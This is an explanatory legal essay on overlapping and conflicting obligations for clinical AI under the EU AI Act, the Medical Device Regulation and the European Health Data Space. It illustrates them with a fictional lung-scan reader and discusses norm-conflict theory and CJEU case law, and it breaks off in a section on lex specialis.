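# Conflicting obligations for clinical AI under the EU AI Act, the Medical Device Regulation and the European Health Data Space

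## The three regulations and the clinical AI system they all reach

Clinical AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to help diagnose, treat or monitor patients. In the European Union, three laws can apply to a single clinical AI product. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), governs the safety and performance of medical devices. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs AI systems in almost every sector, including medicine. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) sets up the European Health Data Space (EHDS) and governs electronic health records and their reuse for research and product development.

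A company that makes clinical AI may therefore have to comply with all three regulations, and a hospital that buys the product may have to comply with parts of them. EU lawmakers have already tried to reduce the duplication. In July 2026 they amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which postponed the Act's heaviest duties. A revision of the MDR proposed by the European Commission (2025) is still pending.

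### An example: software that reads lung scans

A fictional company sells hospitals a program that examines chest CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray images). When the program finds a spot that looks like lung cancer, it marks the spot on the image and writes a short finding into the hospital's electronic record system for the radiologist and the patient's other doctors to read. The company trained the program on patients' scans, biopsy results and other records from hospitals in several EU countries.

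Recital 19 of the MDR (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) treats software as a device when its manufacturer specifically intends it for a medical purpose, but excludes general-purpose software even when a hospital uses it. For example, a photo viewer does not become a medical device when a radiologist opens a scan in it. The lung software is a medical device, and because an outside body has to check it under the MDR before sale, it is also a high-risk AI system, the category that carries the AI Act's main duties. The EHDS matters because the software writes into patient records and its maker needs other people's records to build and improve it.

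### How EU regulations reach a company

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive sets a goal that each country must turn into its own law. The EHDS and the 2026 amending act both end with the standard formula that the regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A company in Portugal and a hospital in Finland can therefore read their duties in the same text, which national courts and authorities must apply.

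National law still fills some gaps. Each country names its supervisory authorities and sets the penalties for many breaches. The maker of the lung software therefore has largely the same duties in all 27 countries, but the inspectors and fines differ.

EU law relies on the CE marking for both physical products and software. Article 2 of the MDR defines this as a mark by which the manufacturer indicates that a device meets the MDR and any other EU product law that requires the mark. No EU agency approves the device the way a medicines regulator approves a drug. A compliant device with the mark can move freely within the EU, and national governments should not obstruct its sale.

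The mark requires a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the product meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer does this alone for the simplest devices. For riskier ones, including the lung software, it must hire a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the task, such as the German testing company TÜV SÜD. The notified body reviews the manufacturer's evidence and quality procedures and issues a certificate, without which the manufacturer may not affix the mark.

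### The Medical Device Regulation

The MDR's two stated aims are a working single market for devices and a high level of protection for patients and users. Article 5 sets the basic rule that a company may sell a device only if the device complies with the regulation when installed, maintained and used as intended.

Most duties fall on the manufacturer, which is whoever makes the device, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. The lung software's manufacturer must run a risk management system, prepare technical documentation and carry out a clinical evaluation, a planned and continuing review of the clinical data on whether the product is safe and works. In practice, this requires evidence on how many cancers the software finds and misses, and how often it raises a false alarm. The manufacturer must keep the documentation available to the authorities for at least ten years after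 it sells the last unit.

The hospital is mainly a user under the MDR and has far fewer duties than the manufacturer. If it wrote the software itself and used it only in-house, Article 5(5) could exempt the software from most of the regulation, though not from the relevant safety and performance requirements. The hospital would have to meet several conditions, including not passing the software to another legal entity and being able to explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs.

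National authorities enforce the MDR. In France, this is ANSM, the agency for medicines and health products. Article 113 leaves penalties to each Member State, so there is no EU-wide maximum fine. Commercial losses are usually a more serious threat to a manufacturer than fines. An authority can order it to withdraw a device from the supply chain or recall it from hospitals, and a device without a valid certificate cannot be sold.

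### The AI Act

Lawmakers wrote the AI Act to encourage the use of trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. For products that already have their own safety law, the Act is meant to supply what that law lacks. Recital 37 of the 2026 amending act lists the risks it should cover: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. The drafters had in mind products like a system that reads CT scans well on average but badly for women, or for images from one brand of scanner.

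The Act places most duties on the provider, which develops an AI system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider of the lung software is also its manufacturer under the MDR. The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and has fewer duties.

How the AI Act applies to a product depends on which section of Annex I lists the law covering that product. The MDR is in Section A, so the Act's high-risk requirements apply to medical devices directly, alongside the MDR. For products in Section B, lawmakers put the AI requirements into the product law itself, and almost none of the AI Act applies directly. The 2026 amending act moved machinery from Section A to Section B, partly because of overlaps, but left medical devices in Section A. The maker of the lung software therefore has to work from two regulations, while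 a maker of AI-controlled factory equipment will find its AI duties in the machinery rules.

The authority that already supervises a Section A product normally supervises its AI too under Article 74 of the AI Act, unless the Member State chooses another. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and has exclusive charge of some AI systems that developers build on their own models. Article 75, as amended, excludes AI systems related to Annex I products from that arrangement. So if a chatbot company built a lung scan reader on its own general-purpose model, the national authority would still supervise the reader.

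Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a provider or deployer that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The highest fines, up to €35 million or 7%, are for practices that the Act bans outright, such as certain kinds of manipulation, and the lung software does not involve any of these. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, except for fines over banned practices. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million could therefore be fined at most €150,000 for breaching high-risk duties, while the maximum for a multinational is at least €15 million.

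### The European Health Data Space

The EHDS covers two uses of the same health records. The first, primary use, is treating the person the records describe. Patients get a right to see their key records online, immediately and free of charge, and health professionals get access to the records of people they are treating, including across borders. To make this possible, every electronic health record system (EHR system) must contain two standard software components, one that exchanges data in a common European format and one that logs who looked at which data and when.

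Secondary use covers purposes beyond the patient's own care, such as research and official statistics, and explicitly includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms in medical devices and AI systems. A company that wants records for this applies to a health data access body, a national public authority that grants permits. The organisations holding the data must then supply them, and the company works on them in a secure environment that the authority controls.

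The European Health Data Space regulation places duties on more kinds of parties than the other two regulations do. Makers of record systems have product duties, as do makers of medical devices who claim that their device can exchange data with the standard components of those systems. The maker of the lung software is likely to make that claim. A hospital is a "health data holder" and must make its data available. The company can be a "health data user" when it receives records under a permit. It can also be a holder, because the definition includes firms that develop products for the health sector and have health data of their own.

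Enforcement is divided in the same way:

- Digital health authorities oversee the patient-care half, and market surveillance authorities check the record systems. For a medical device that claims to work with those systems, Article 43(7) gives the task to the device authorities under the MDR.
- Health data access bodies supervise secondary use, and they can fine both holders and users.

The national device authority would therefore usually supervise the lung software as a product under all three regulations, while a different authority supervises the data behind it.

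Fines under the rules on secondary use have two tiers. A hospital that fails in its duty to provide data, or a company that processes records outside the terms of its permit, can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum doubles to €20 million or 4% for four breaches: using the data for a prohibited purpose, such as marketing or setting insurance premiums; taking personal data out of the secure environment; trying to identify the patients; and ignoring an enforcement measure. Each Member State decides whether and how far its public hospitals can be fined.

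Fines may not be the most serious penalty for an AI developer, because a health data access body can also revoke its permit and bar it from EHDS data for up to five years. A data holder that repeatedly refuses to cooperate can lose the right to apply for other people's data for the same period, while still having to share its own. For breaches outside these rules, such as a non-compliant record system, member states again set the penalties and have until 26 March 2027 to notify the Commission of them.

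### The GDPR beneath all three

None of the three regulations replaces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679), which has been the EU's general law on personal data since May 2018. Personal data are any information about an identifiable living person. Whoever decides why and how to process such data is the "controller" and needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, a legal obligation or a task in the public interest. Health data belong to a special category that controllers may not process unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as those for medical care and scientific research. Data that no longer relate to an identifiable person are anonymous and fall outside the GDPR.

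In the example, the hospital is the controller when it uses a patient's scan for diagnosis. The company is normally a controller when it decides to train its software on that scan, and it needs its own legal basis. Each country's data protection authority enforces these rules and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. The upper tier of fines in the EHDS has the same ceiling.

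All three regulations build on the GDPR, most closely the EHDS, which adds to people's existing rights. Under the GDPR, a hospital has up to one month to answer a patient who asks for a copy of the record, and according to recital 9 of the EHDS, many still answer on paper or with scanned documents. The EHDS gives patients immediate online access to the most important categories of data. It also lets people opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, a right that data protection authorities enforce with GDPR-level fines.

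Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended, leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two provisions. One, the new Article 4a, lets developers process sensitive data under strict conditions when they need to find and correct bias. The other concerns supervised test programmes known as regulatory sandboxes. The MDR contains little on data protection beyond a short article that refers to general data protection law.

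### When the duties begin

The MDR already applies, while the AI Act and the EHDS apply in stages. The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices. Technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that were supposed to supervise and certify. The 2026 amending act, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

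| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2021 | The MDR applies. |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's bans on certain practices apply, along with a duty on providers and deployers to promote AI literacy among their staff. |
| 25 March 2025 | The EHDS enters into force, with its main duties still to come. |
| 2 August 2026 | General application date of the AI Act, without the high-risk duties. |
| 26 March 2027 | General application date of the EHDS. Member States must have named their digital health authorities and health data access bodies. |
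| 2 December 2027 | AI Act high-risk duties apply to Annex III uses. |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act high-risk duties apply to AI in Annex I products, including medical devices. |
| 26 March 2029 | Most EHDS rules on secondary use apply. Primary-use rules apply to patient summaries, electronic prescriptions and records of dispensed medicines. |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk AI systems intended for use by public authorities to comply with the AI Act. |
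| 26 March 2031 | EHDS primary-use rules extend to medical images and imaging reports, test results and discharge reports. Secondary-use rules extend to further data, including genetic data and data from clinical trials. |

The lung software is high-risk because of the MDR, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements start to apply on 2 August 2028, not on the earlier date. Under Article 111(2), as amended, a high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. According to Recital 39 of the amending act, the date the first unit was placed on the market determines whether the exemption covers all units of the same type and model. If the company lawfully installs the software in one hospital in July 2028, it can keep selling the same version to others for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. A competitor that launches an equivalent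 product that September must meet them from the first sale.

The exemption is weaker than it looks because AI products usually keep changing, and a major redesign ends it. Systems intended for public authorities also face a 2030 deadline. Article 111(2) does not define a public authority, so it is unclear whether a publicly owned hospital counts as one. A company that sells mostly to public hospitals would be unwise to plan on keeping an old version in use past that deadline.

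Formally, all three regulations first bind the example together on 26 March 2027, when the EHDS reaches its general application date and the MDR and the AI literacy duty also apply. But the EHDS duties that start that day fall mostly on governments, so a company or hospital would notice little. Although Article 105 of the EHDS does not expressly postpone the article on the duties of record system makers, those duties depend on technical requirements that do not apply until 2029 at the earliest.

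From 26 March 2029, the company must meet the MDR's requirements and, for any version it launched or substantially redesigned after 2 August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk requirements. From the same date, the hospital must provide data from its patient records when a health data access body requests them under a permit. The company can apply for such data to train or test its next version, and it may have to share data it holds. Training done before 26 March 2029 remains subject to the GDPR, national law and the company's contracts with the hospitals that supplied the records.

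The EHDS rules for the software's link to the hospital record start later still. The software's finding is part of an imaging report, and the rules on exchanging those reports start on 26 March 2031. Article 105 refers to categories of data and record systems but not to medical devices, though the natural reading is that a device's start date depends on the category of data it handles. If the company added a function that reads the patient summary, for instance to check for earlier cancers, the EHDS requirements for that function could apply two years sooner, in March 2029.

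## What counts as a conflict between obligations

Some people who work with the three regulations use "conflict" to mean duplicate paperwork, while others use it to mean rules that no company could follow at the same time. A company can deal with duplicate paperwork itself by writing one document for both laws. If two rules are incompatible, it needs to know which one takes precedence.

Two provisions overlap when they require the same or similar things, so that one action can satisfy both. If two laws each require the maker of the lung software to describe how it tested the program, a single test report may be enough.

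Two provisions are in tension when a company can obey both, but obeying one makes the other harder to meet or partly defeats its purpose. Suppose one law required an on-screen warning before every result, and another required a design that lets radiologists work quickly. The company could comply with both, but each warning would slow radiologists down a little.

Two provisions strictly conflict when obeying one necessarily breaches the other. Most duties in product law apply only to companies that sell something, so a company could escape any two incompatible rules by leaving the market. If that counted as obeying both, product laws could almost never conflict. The useful test is therefore whether a company that sells the product can obey both provisions.

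### Four combinations of two rules

Legal theorists distinguish between rules that command an action, prohibit it or permit it. An exemption permits someone not to do what another rule commands. Munzer (1973), in *Validity and Legal Conflicts*, adds that a full statement of a duty specifies a person, an action and the circumstances in which the duty applies. Two rules can conflict only if all three match. A duty on the company that makes the lung software and a ban that binds only the hospital may work badly together, but neither party has to break the law.

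The simplest combination is two identical commands. If two laws require a risk management system, one system that fits both descriptions satisfies both laws, even if the company has to show it to two authorities.

When one command is stricter than the other, the company can usually satisfy both by following the stricter one. For example, a company that meets the MDR's duty to keep technical documentation for at least ten years would also comply with a law that required at least five. Yip (2024), in *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law*, discusses a well-known example in which one treaty sets copyright protection at forty years and another at fifty. If forty years is a minimum, a state that protects works for fifty complies with both. If the first treaty also requires that anyone may copy the work after forty years, it implicitly prohibits longer protection, and the state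 cannot comply with both treaties between years forty and fifty.

Cases where one law permits what another prohibits are harder to classify. Suppose one law allows the company to keep old scans and another forbids it. The company can comply with both laws by deleting the scans, because it does not have to use the permission, but the permission is then useless.

A conflict between a command and a prohibition is the only kind in which complying with both rules is always impossible. Munzer's example is a rule that requires all doctors to treat people they find injured on the road and another that forbids them to do so. A doctor who finds an injured person breaches the prohibition by treating them and the command by not treating them.

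| Combination | Example | Can one company obey both? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical commands | Both laws require a test report. | Yes, with one action | Overlap |
| A strict and a lenient command | One law requires storage for at least ten years, the other for at least five. | Yes, by following the strict one | Overlap, or tension if the lenient law aimed to spare companies the cost |
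| A permission and a prohibition | One law allows the company to keep scans, the other forbids it. | Yes, by not using the permission | Tension, though some lawyers call it a conflict |
| A command and a prohibition | One law requires the company to keep scans, the other forbids it. | No | Strict conflict |

### The narrow and the broad definition

The dispute about permissions comes from international law, where no single legislature coordinates the thousands of treaties that states sign. In 1953 the British lawyer Wilfred Jenks proposed that a conflict in the strict sense exists only where a party to two treaties "cannot simultaneously comply with its obligations under both treaties" (quoted in Yip). He called other differences "divergence". Under this definition, a permission never conflicts with a prohibition.

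The main argument for the narrow definition is caution. When lawyers find a conflict, they usually have to set aside a rule that a legislature validly adopted, which seems reasonable only when there is no way to obey both rules. Someone who can obey both by giving up a permission breaks no law, so lawyers don't need to set aside either rule.

Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of 'Norm Conflict' in International Law and Legal Theory*, argues that lawyers should recognize a conflict between a permission and a prohibition before deciding which one prevails. They have established principles for that decision, such as preferring the later rule or the more specific one. Under the narrow definition, a permission cannot conflict with a prohibition, so lawyers never reach those principles and the prohibition wins by default. If a 2010 law forbids companies to keep scans after a diagnosis, and in 2025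 the same legislature expressly allows makers of medical software to keep them, there is no conflict under the narrow definition. The companies must still delete the scans, and the 2025 law has no effect. Vranes would instead use a "test of violation" taken from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, under which two rules conflict if obeying or using one would violate the other. Using the 2025 permission violates the 2010 ban, so the two rules conflict, and a court can ask which one the legislature meant to prevail.

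Vranes's argument is the stronger one for courts, because a legislature that writes an explicit permission presumably wants it to have some effect. A company, though, can always stay within the law by giving up a permission, perhaps at great cost, whereas it cannot obey both a command and a prohibition of the same act. A permission blocked by a prohibition should therefore be classed as a tension, although a court may still have to decide which of the two prevails.

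Munzer's account fits this reading. Munzer distinguishes conflicts between the rules themselves from conflicts that arise on a particular occasion, when someone acts. A permission and a prohibition conflict as rules, but normally conflict on a particular occasion only when someone uses the permission. Munzer allows an exception where law or morality strongly favours using it. If public policy, medical ethics and even a reward all encourage doctors to treat injured people, a ban on treatment puts them in a quandary whether or not they act on the permission. The EHDS may produce cases of this kind, since lawmakers created its permits for using health records in the hope that researchers and companies would apply for them.

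Munzer also excludes what he calls bare permissions, which exist only because no law addresses the conduct. If a country with no law on alcohol later bans its sale, the ban does not conflict with the earlier absence of a law. Likewise, if the AI Act imposes a duty on a manufacturer of medical software in an area the MDR does not regulate, that duty does not conflict with the MDR.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, defined conflict more broadly still. It found one wherever two rules "suggest different ways of dealing with a problem", according to *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006), a post on a trade law blog. Unlike some World Trade Organization rulings, the Commission did not require the two rules to deal with the same subject matter. Yip objects that its definition could turn every pair of rules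 on the same problem into a conflict. By that standard, the MDR and the AI Act would conflict almost everywhere, and the term would no longer distinguish the cases in which a company needs help.

Yip also objects to the narrow definition. International law forbids a state to invade another, yet it requires an occupying army to keep public order, by force if necessary. On paper, an unlawful occupier faces both a prohibition and a command, but lawyers rarely call this a conflict because the two rules have compatible aims. The example is weaker than it looks, because an unlawful occupier can obey both rules by leaving, and nobody thinks it has a right to stay. Both the MDR and the AI Act allow companies to sell medical software, so telling a company to leave the market does not adequately resolve a conflict between its obligations.

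### The Court of Justice's test

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has defined "conflict" for the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which bans misleading and aggressive selling. Under Article 3(4), if the directive conflicts with other EU rules on specific aspects of unfair selling, those rules prevail. The leading judgment is *Wind Tre* (2018, joined cases C-54/17 and C-55/17).

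Two phone companies in Italy, Wind and Vodafone, sold SIM cards with voicemail and internet services already switched on. Customers paid for using these services unless they asked to have them turned off, and nobody had told them beforehand that the services were there or what they cost. In 2012 the Italian competition authority fined Wind €200,000 and Vodafone €250,000. The companies argued that EU telecoms law already covered their conduct, so only the telecoms regulator could punish them. A regional court agreed and annulled the fines. On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the CJEU whether a "conflict" required a radical contradiction, or whether it was enough for the telecoms rules to differ.

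The CJEU set a demanding test. A conflict "goes beyond a mere disparity or simple difference" and involves a divergence that no "unifying formula" can overcome to let both rules exist side by side. It arises only where other EU rules impose obligations incompatible with the directive in a way that leaves businesses "no margin for discretion". Telecoms law required certain information in the contract but had no rules on charging people for services they had not ordered, and it expressly left consumer law unaffected. So there was no conflict, and the competition authority could act. *SIM cards with pre-installed services can be an aggressive practice* (2018), a commentary on a consumer law blog, notes that the judges agreed with their Advocate General (the adviser who gives an opinion before the judgment) that "conflict" is a strong term, although they rejected his narrower view of aggressive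 selling.

Whether two obligations conflict under this test depends mostly on how much discretion the laws leave. If a law prescribes a result but leaves the method open, a company has to choose a method that also satisfies the other law, if such a method exists. Broadly worded duties will therefore seldom conflict. Conflict is more likely where both laws fix the details.

In April 2026 the CJEU applied the same test to an EU regulation on food information in *Lidl Italia Srl v Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2026). Lidl had sold pasta in packaging that stressed its Italian origin, although much of the wheat came from elsewhere. The competition authority fined it €1 million under consumer law. Lidl argued that only the food rules applied, for which Italian law sets a maximum fine of €24,000. The CJEU held that consumer law could apply as well, because it protects consumers'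 economic choices and the food rules, which also protect their health and safety, complement it. The court added that a practice that meets all the requirements of the food rules may not, in principle, be prohibited under the general directive. This limit bears on permissions because it protects companies that follow the specific rule, but it does not widen the court's definition of conflict.

Much of the reasoning behind this test is not specific to consumer law and could carry over to clinical AI, although formally the test interprets one clause of a consumer directive, and the MDR, the AI Act and the EHDS each have their own provisions on how they relate to other laws. The same EU institutions adopted all three regulations, and a court will normally prefer a reading that lets each of them apply. The directive also fills gaps left by more specific laws, much as the AI Act adds to product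 laws that do not deal with AI's particular risks. A manufacturer that tried to avoid the AI Act's fines by arguing that the MDR already covers safety would probably fail, as Lidl did.

The analogy is weaker for permissions, including those in the EHDS, because the *Wind Tre* test refers only to incompatible obligations. Neither case involved rules that were impossible to combine, since Wind, Vodafone and Lidl could all have obeyed both sets of rules by informing their customers properly. The judgments are therefore better evidence of what the CJEU will refuse to call a conflict than of how it would handle one.

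### Two invented examples

Suppose one law requires the maker of the lung software to keep the result of every scan for ten years, so that inspectors can investigate missed cancers, and another requires it to erase patients' names after five years. The company can obey both laws, because the first does not require the results to carry names. After five years it can replace each name with a random number and keep the results for another five. This may make some investigations harder, which is a tension between the laws but not a conflict.

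If the first law instead required the company to keep each result with the patient's name for ten years, the company could obey both laws for only the first five. After that, keeping the name would breach the second law and erasing it would breach the first. The company would have no discretion to avoid a breach, so this would be a strict conflict under Jenks's and Vranes's definitions and the CJEU's test. Lawmakers can prevent such a conflict with a short exception, as the GDPR does by limiting the right to erasure where a legal obligation requires the controller to process the data.

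### What the industry means by "conflicting requirements"

In an undated leaflet, *Impact of proposed AIA on patients, clinicians, and medical device industry*, COCIR, the European trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, complained that the proposed AI Act "uses different definitions and imposes conflicting requirements". Most of its specific complaints concern cost and delay. COCIR predicted that compliance costs would rise by 30–40% and that EU conformity assessments would take three times as long as those in the United States. These are tensions at most, and the forecasts came from an interested party writing about a text that lawmakers later changed. COCIR also warned that conflicts with medical device law would keep some devices from European patients altogether. That could describe a strict conflict, but COCIR does not identify any two provisions that a manufacturer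 could not comply with at the same time.

Complaints about the adopted Act are more detailed. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Treat AI Act as part of EU 'regulatory lasagna' for devices*, reports a conference talk in which Erik Vollebregt, a medical device lawyer, described "friction points" between the Act and the MDR. The MDR refers to manufacturers and users where the AI Act refers to providers and deployers, so a combined technical file has to keep explaining which law's terms it is using. Both laws require incident reports and a quality system, though Vollebregt considers the two quality systems completely different. In the terms used here, these are tensions, because they are overlaps that have become expensive. A company can define its terms twice and run a quality system that covers both sets of requirements, though it may need more staff.

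Chakraborty and Setty (2026), who are in the same profession, write in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* that the two laws "are designed to function together without conflict". They also note that key terms differ and that the laws' risk classes do not always match. Their view is compatible with Vollebregt's, since a manufacturer can find two quality systems a heavy burden and still comply with both.

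## Which provision prevails when two EU regulations disagree

Two laws meant to work together can still contain provisions that a company cannot both obey, or a ban that makes a permission useless. In national law, which provision prevails often depends on rank. A constitution overrides a statute, and a statute overrides a minister's decree. EU law also has a ranking, but the MDR, the AI Act and the EHDS all have the same rank.

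### Three laws of equal rank

*EU Constitutional Law* (Lenaerts, Van Nuffel and Corthaut, 2021) places the founding treaties, the general principles of EU law and fundamental rights at the top of the EU's hierarchy of laws. International agreements that the EU has concluded come next, then legislative acts, and then the delegated and implementing acts with which the Commission usually fills in details. An act's form does not affect its rank, so a regulation does not outrank a directive.

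The European Parliament and the Council adopted all three regulations as legislative acts under the same procedure, so none outranks the others, regardless of the size of its fines or how much of the economy it covers. The GDPR has the same rank, but it usually prevails in practice because other laws contain clauses that leave it unaffected and because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data.

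An EU regulation does prevail over the Commission's detailed rules, which rank below it. The EHDS leaves many technical specifications for record systems to Commission implementing acts. If one of these required the lung software to transmit data in a way that the MDR forbids, the MDR would prevail.

Courts have several ways to resolve conflicts between laws of equal rank, and no treaty fixes the order in which to use them. A court would sensibly check first whether the legislature has expressly said which provision prevails, and then whether the two can be read so that both apply. It needs to ask which provision is more specific or more recent only if neither step works.

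### What "without prejudice" means

Legislators often state in a law how it relates to other laws, usually with the formula "without prejudice to". De Graaff's (2020) study of overlapping EU rules, *Concurrence in European Private Law*, finds that the CJEU treats such statements as decisive. Usually, however, they establish only that the new law does not displace the old one, so both apply.

De Graaff's example is *BEST v Visys* (2013, case C-657/11), a dispute between two makers of laser technology. Visys used a web address that contained the name of its competitor BEST, and BEST complained of misleading advertising. Visys replied that the EU's e-commerce directive does not treat a domain name as commercial communication, and that the advertising directive should be read the same way. The CJEU disagreed because the two directives had different objectives and the e-commerce directive was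 expressly without prejudice to existing consumer protection. The advertising rules therefore covered the web address even though the e-commerce rules did not.

Visys could have obeyed both directives by choosing another address, so *BEST v Visys* did not require the court to decide which law yields when it is impossible to obey both. It is reasonable to infer that the law containing the formula should yield, because applying it would take something away from the other law, which the formula rules out.

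### The clauses in the AI Act

When the European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, it rewrote Article 2(7), under which the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, with two exceptions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that only one exception changed. That exception, Article 10(5) in the 2024 text, let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. Its replacement, Article 4a, also lets deployers, and providers of other AI systems and models, do this.

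Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, a company cannot use a duty in that Act as an excuse for breaching the GDPR. If the maker of the lung software decides it needs more scans to meet the Act's standards for training data, it must still have a legal basis under the GDPR for using them.

The exception for bias is also narrow. If the company wants to know whether its software misses more cancers in patients of one ethnic group, Article 4a allows it to use data on ethnic origin only if this is "strictly necessary" and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. These conditions apply in addition to those of the GDPR, and recital 9 of the amending act links them to the GDPR's own exception for reasons of substantial public interest. The company therefore complies with both laws at once.

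Article 2(7) does not make clear how the AI Act relates to the EHDS. It lists four laws that the Act does not affect, and the EHDS is not one of them. A broader sentence confirms that "Union law on the protection of personal data" applies to data processed under the Act. The EHDS is partly such a law, since it gives patients rights over their records and is based in part on the treaty article on data protection. A lawyer could therefore argue that its patient rights apply whenever a company handles records to meet an AI Act duty. Even then, the broader sentence only confirms that those rights apply, without ranking them above the Act.

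Article 8(2) is the main clause on the AI Act's relationship with the MDR, and the 2026 amendments did not change it. It makes the provider responsible for ensuring that its product is "fully compliant with all applicable requirements" of EU product law. A manufacturer therefore cannot defend a breach of the AI Act by pointing to its MDR certificate, or the reverse. The provider may, however, build the testing, reporting and documentation that the AI Act requires into procedures it already runs under the MDR. Article 9(10) allows the same for risk management, and Article 11(2) requires a single set of technical documentation for both laws.

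These provisions deal with duplicate work. They do not cover what a manufacturer should do if the two laws impose incompatible requirements, in which case it could not be "fully compliant" with both. Article 8(2) also does not help with the EHDS, because it allows paperwork to be merged only into procedures under the product laws listed in Section A of Annex I, which do not include the EHDS.

Article 2(9) of the AI Act comes closer to a tie-breaker. It says the Act is without prejudice to other EU rules on "consumer protection and product safety". It does not name the MDR, but patient safety is one of that regulation's main aims. If an AI Act duty forced the manufacturer to breach an MDR safety requirement, Article 2(9) would be a good argument for following the MDR. The argument is weaker for MDR provisions that have little to do with safety, such as administrative rules, and it must be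 weighed against the requirement of full compliance in Article 8(2).

### The clauses in the EHDS

When the European Union adopted the EHDS in February 2025, it put several such clauses into Article 1.

| Clause | What the EHDS leaves unaffected | Consequence for the lung software |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1(3) | Other EU law on access to, sharing, reuse and processing of health data, "in particular" the GDPR and seven other named acts | The company must still comply with the GDPR when it works on hospital records. |
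| Article 1(5) | The MDR, its sister regulation on diagnostic tests and the AI Act, as regards the security of devices and AI systems that interact with record systems | The MDR and the AI Act keep their full force on protecting the software against attacks. |
| Article 1(6) | Laws on processing health data for reporting, answering information requests and proving or checking compliance | The company can use scans to show an authority that it meets the law, under the rules that already govern this. |
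| Article 1(7) | Specific laws that give health data to public bodies, or to private bodies with a public task | A public cancer registry keeps the access that national law gives it. |
| Article 1(8) | Access for secondary use agreed by contract or administrative arrangement | The company can continue to obtain scans under a contract with a hospital. |

Article 1(3) of the EHDS Regulation gives precedence to the GDPR, which it names in a list of protected EU laws. The list omits the AI Act, but the words "in particular" show that it is not exhaustive. Article 4a of the AI Act governs the processing of sensitive data, including health data, so the clause probably protects it too. It is less clear whether the clause protects the AI Act's quality standards for training data, which apply to all kinds of data.

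Article 1(5) names the MDR and the AI Act, but only for "security". In English, the word suggests protection against hacking and leaks. German and French normally use one word (*Sicherheit*, *sécurité*) for both security and safety, and the CJEU treats all language versions as equally authentic. A court that compared them might extend the clause to patient safety, which would cover most of the MDR. On either reading, the clause does not cover the software's data exchange format or the sharing of records for research.

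The AI Act and the EHDS could also each give way to the other in a dispute over the security of an AI system connected to patient records. The AI Act leaves product safety law unaffected, and some of the EHDS rules on record systems arguably belong to that category. The EHDS leaves the AI Act unaffected as regards security. The only sensible conclusion would be that both apply, and a court would need another basis for deciding which prevails.

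### Reading both provisions so that they fit

De Graaff argues that when the legislature has not expressly said which provision prevails, the CJEU starts by giving each rule the greatest possible effect, and lets one rule restrict another only if the legislature intended that.

In *Travel Vac* (1999, case C-423/97), a Spanish buyer cancelled a timeshare contract for a holiday apartment after three days. Spain had not yet put the EU directive on timeshare contracts into national law, so he relied on the directive on contracts made away from business premises. The CJEU accepted that this directive could also cover a timeshare contract, since neither directive excluded the other.

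Recital 64 of the AI Act supports this approach for medical devices. It calls for "simultaneous and complementary application" of the Act and existing product laws, because those laws do not deal with the risks specific to AI (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 64 Compliance with other Union law*). Recitals help courts interpret articles but cannot override them. *The European Health Data Space is in force*, by the law firm Kennedys, similarly says that the EHDS overlays existing product and data protection law and does not replace it.

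The AI Act's rule on training data shows how such an interpretation might work. Article 10(3) requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete for the intended purpose. The GDPR requires companies to use no more personal data than they need. The two laws would conflict if a complete data set had to include everything the hospital knows about each patient. Because completeness depends on the intended purpose, a court could hold that a data set for software that looks for lung cancer is complete when it includes the scans, the biopsy results and the characteristics needed to check for bias. The company could then leave out the patients' addresses and comply with both laws.

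A court can interpret a law only within the meanings its words allow, so it cannot reconcile a duty to keep a patient's name for ten years with a duty to erase it after five. The AI Act often uses broad terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", which leave much more room for interpretation.

### The more specific provision

A specific rule normally prevails over a general one, because a legislature that has thought about a particular situation probably wants its special solution to apply there. Lawyers call this principle *lex specialis*. Lenaerts and colleagues add that the specific provision prevails only if it was meant to limit or replace the general one.

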